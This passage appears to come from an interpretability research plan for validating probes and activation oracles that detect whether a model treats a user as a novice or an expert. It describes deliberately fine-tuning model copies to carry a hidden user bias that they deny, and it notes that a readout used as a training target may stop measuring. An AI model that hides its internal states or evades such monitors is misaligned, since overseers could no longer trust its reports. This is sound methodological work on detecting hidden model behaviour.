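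Next we ask an activation oracle whether the user is a novice or an expert, then repeat the question with the options reversed, as Donnelly and colleagues did with "evaluation" and "deployment". If the answer stays the same, the oracle isn't choosing by position. We also ask without supplying any activations. If the oracle still outputs "novice", its agreement with the probe is no evidence that the probe is right. The oracle could also reconstruct the text from the activations and infer the answer from that. To make this harder, we use conversations in which the user never mentions their experience but makes a typical beginner's mistake early on, and we take the activations after the subject has changed.

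If the readouts detect nothing in some conversations, we need to know whether they could have detected the state had it been there. Cywiński and colleagues say that their method for planting the user's gender would work for almost any attribute, so we train one copy of the model to treat every user as a novice and another to treat every user as an expert. Both copies deny doing this. The probe should give the novice copy higher scores than the expert copy on identical neutral prompts. That result would rule out a probe that can't detect the state at all, or that only detects fine-tuning. It wouldn't show that the probe can detect a weaker version that occurs naturally.

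We then use the probe to predict which edits to a conversation will make the model stop explaining basic terms, and write the predictions down before testing them. If someone with the probe's scores predicts better than someone with only the conversation, the scores add information beyond what a reader could see. If not, the probe may still be right, but it isn't useful for this purpose.

Finally, we shift the activations along the probe's direction from "novice" towards "expert". If the model stops explaining basic terms, and a random shift of the same size has no such effect, we can rule out general disruption as the cause. The direction might still represent a simple writing style rather than the user's experience. To test this, we ask the model to recommend a programming book and to write a message to a senior engineer on the user's behalf. If the direction represents the user's experience,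 the shift should change which book the model recommends, but it needn't make the message more technical. If the shift changes the style of both responses but not the book recommended, "simple style" is a better name for what the probe detects.

These results would apply only to the version of the model we tested. We would have to repeat the checks after further training, and a readout that developers use as a training target may stop measuring what it did before.
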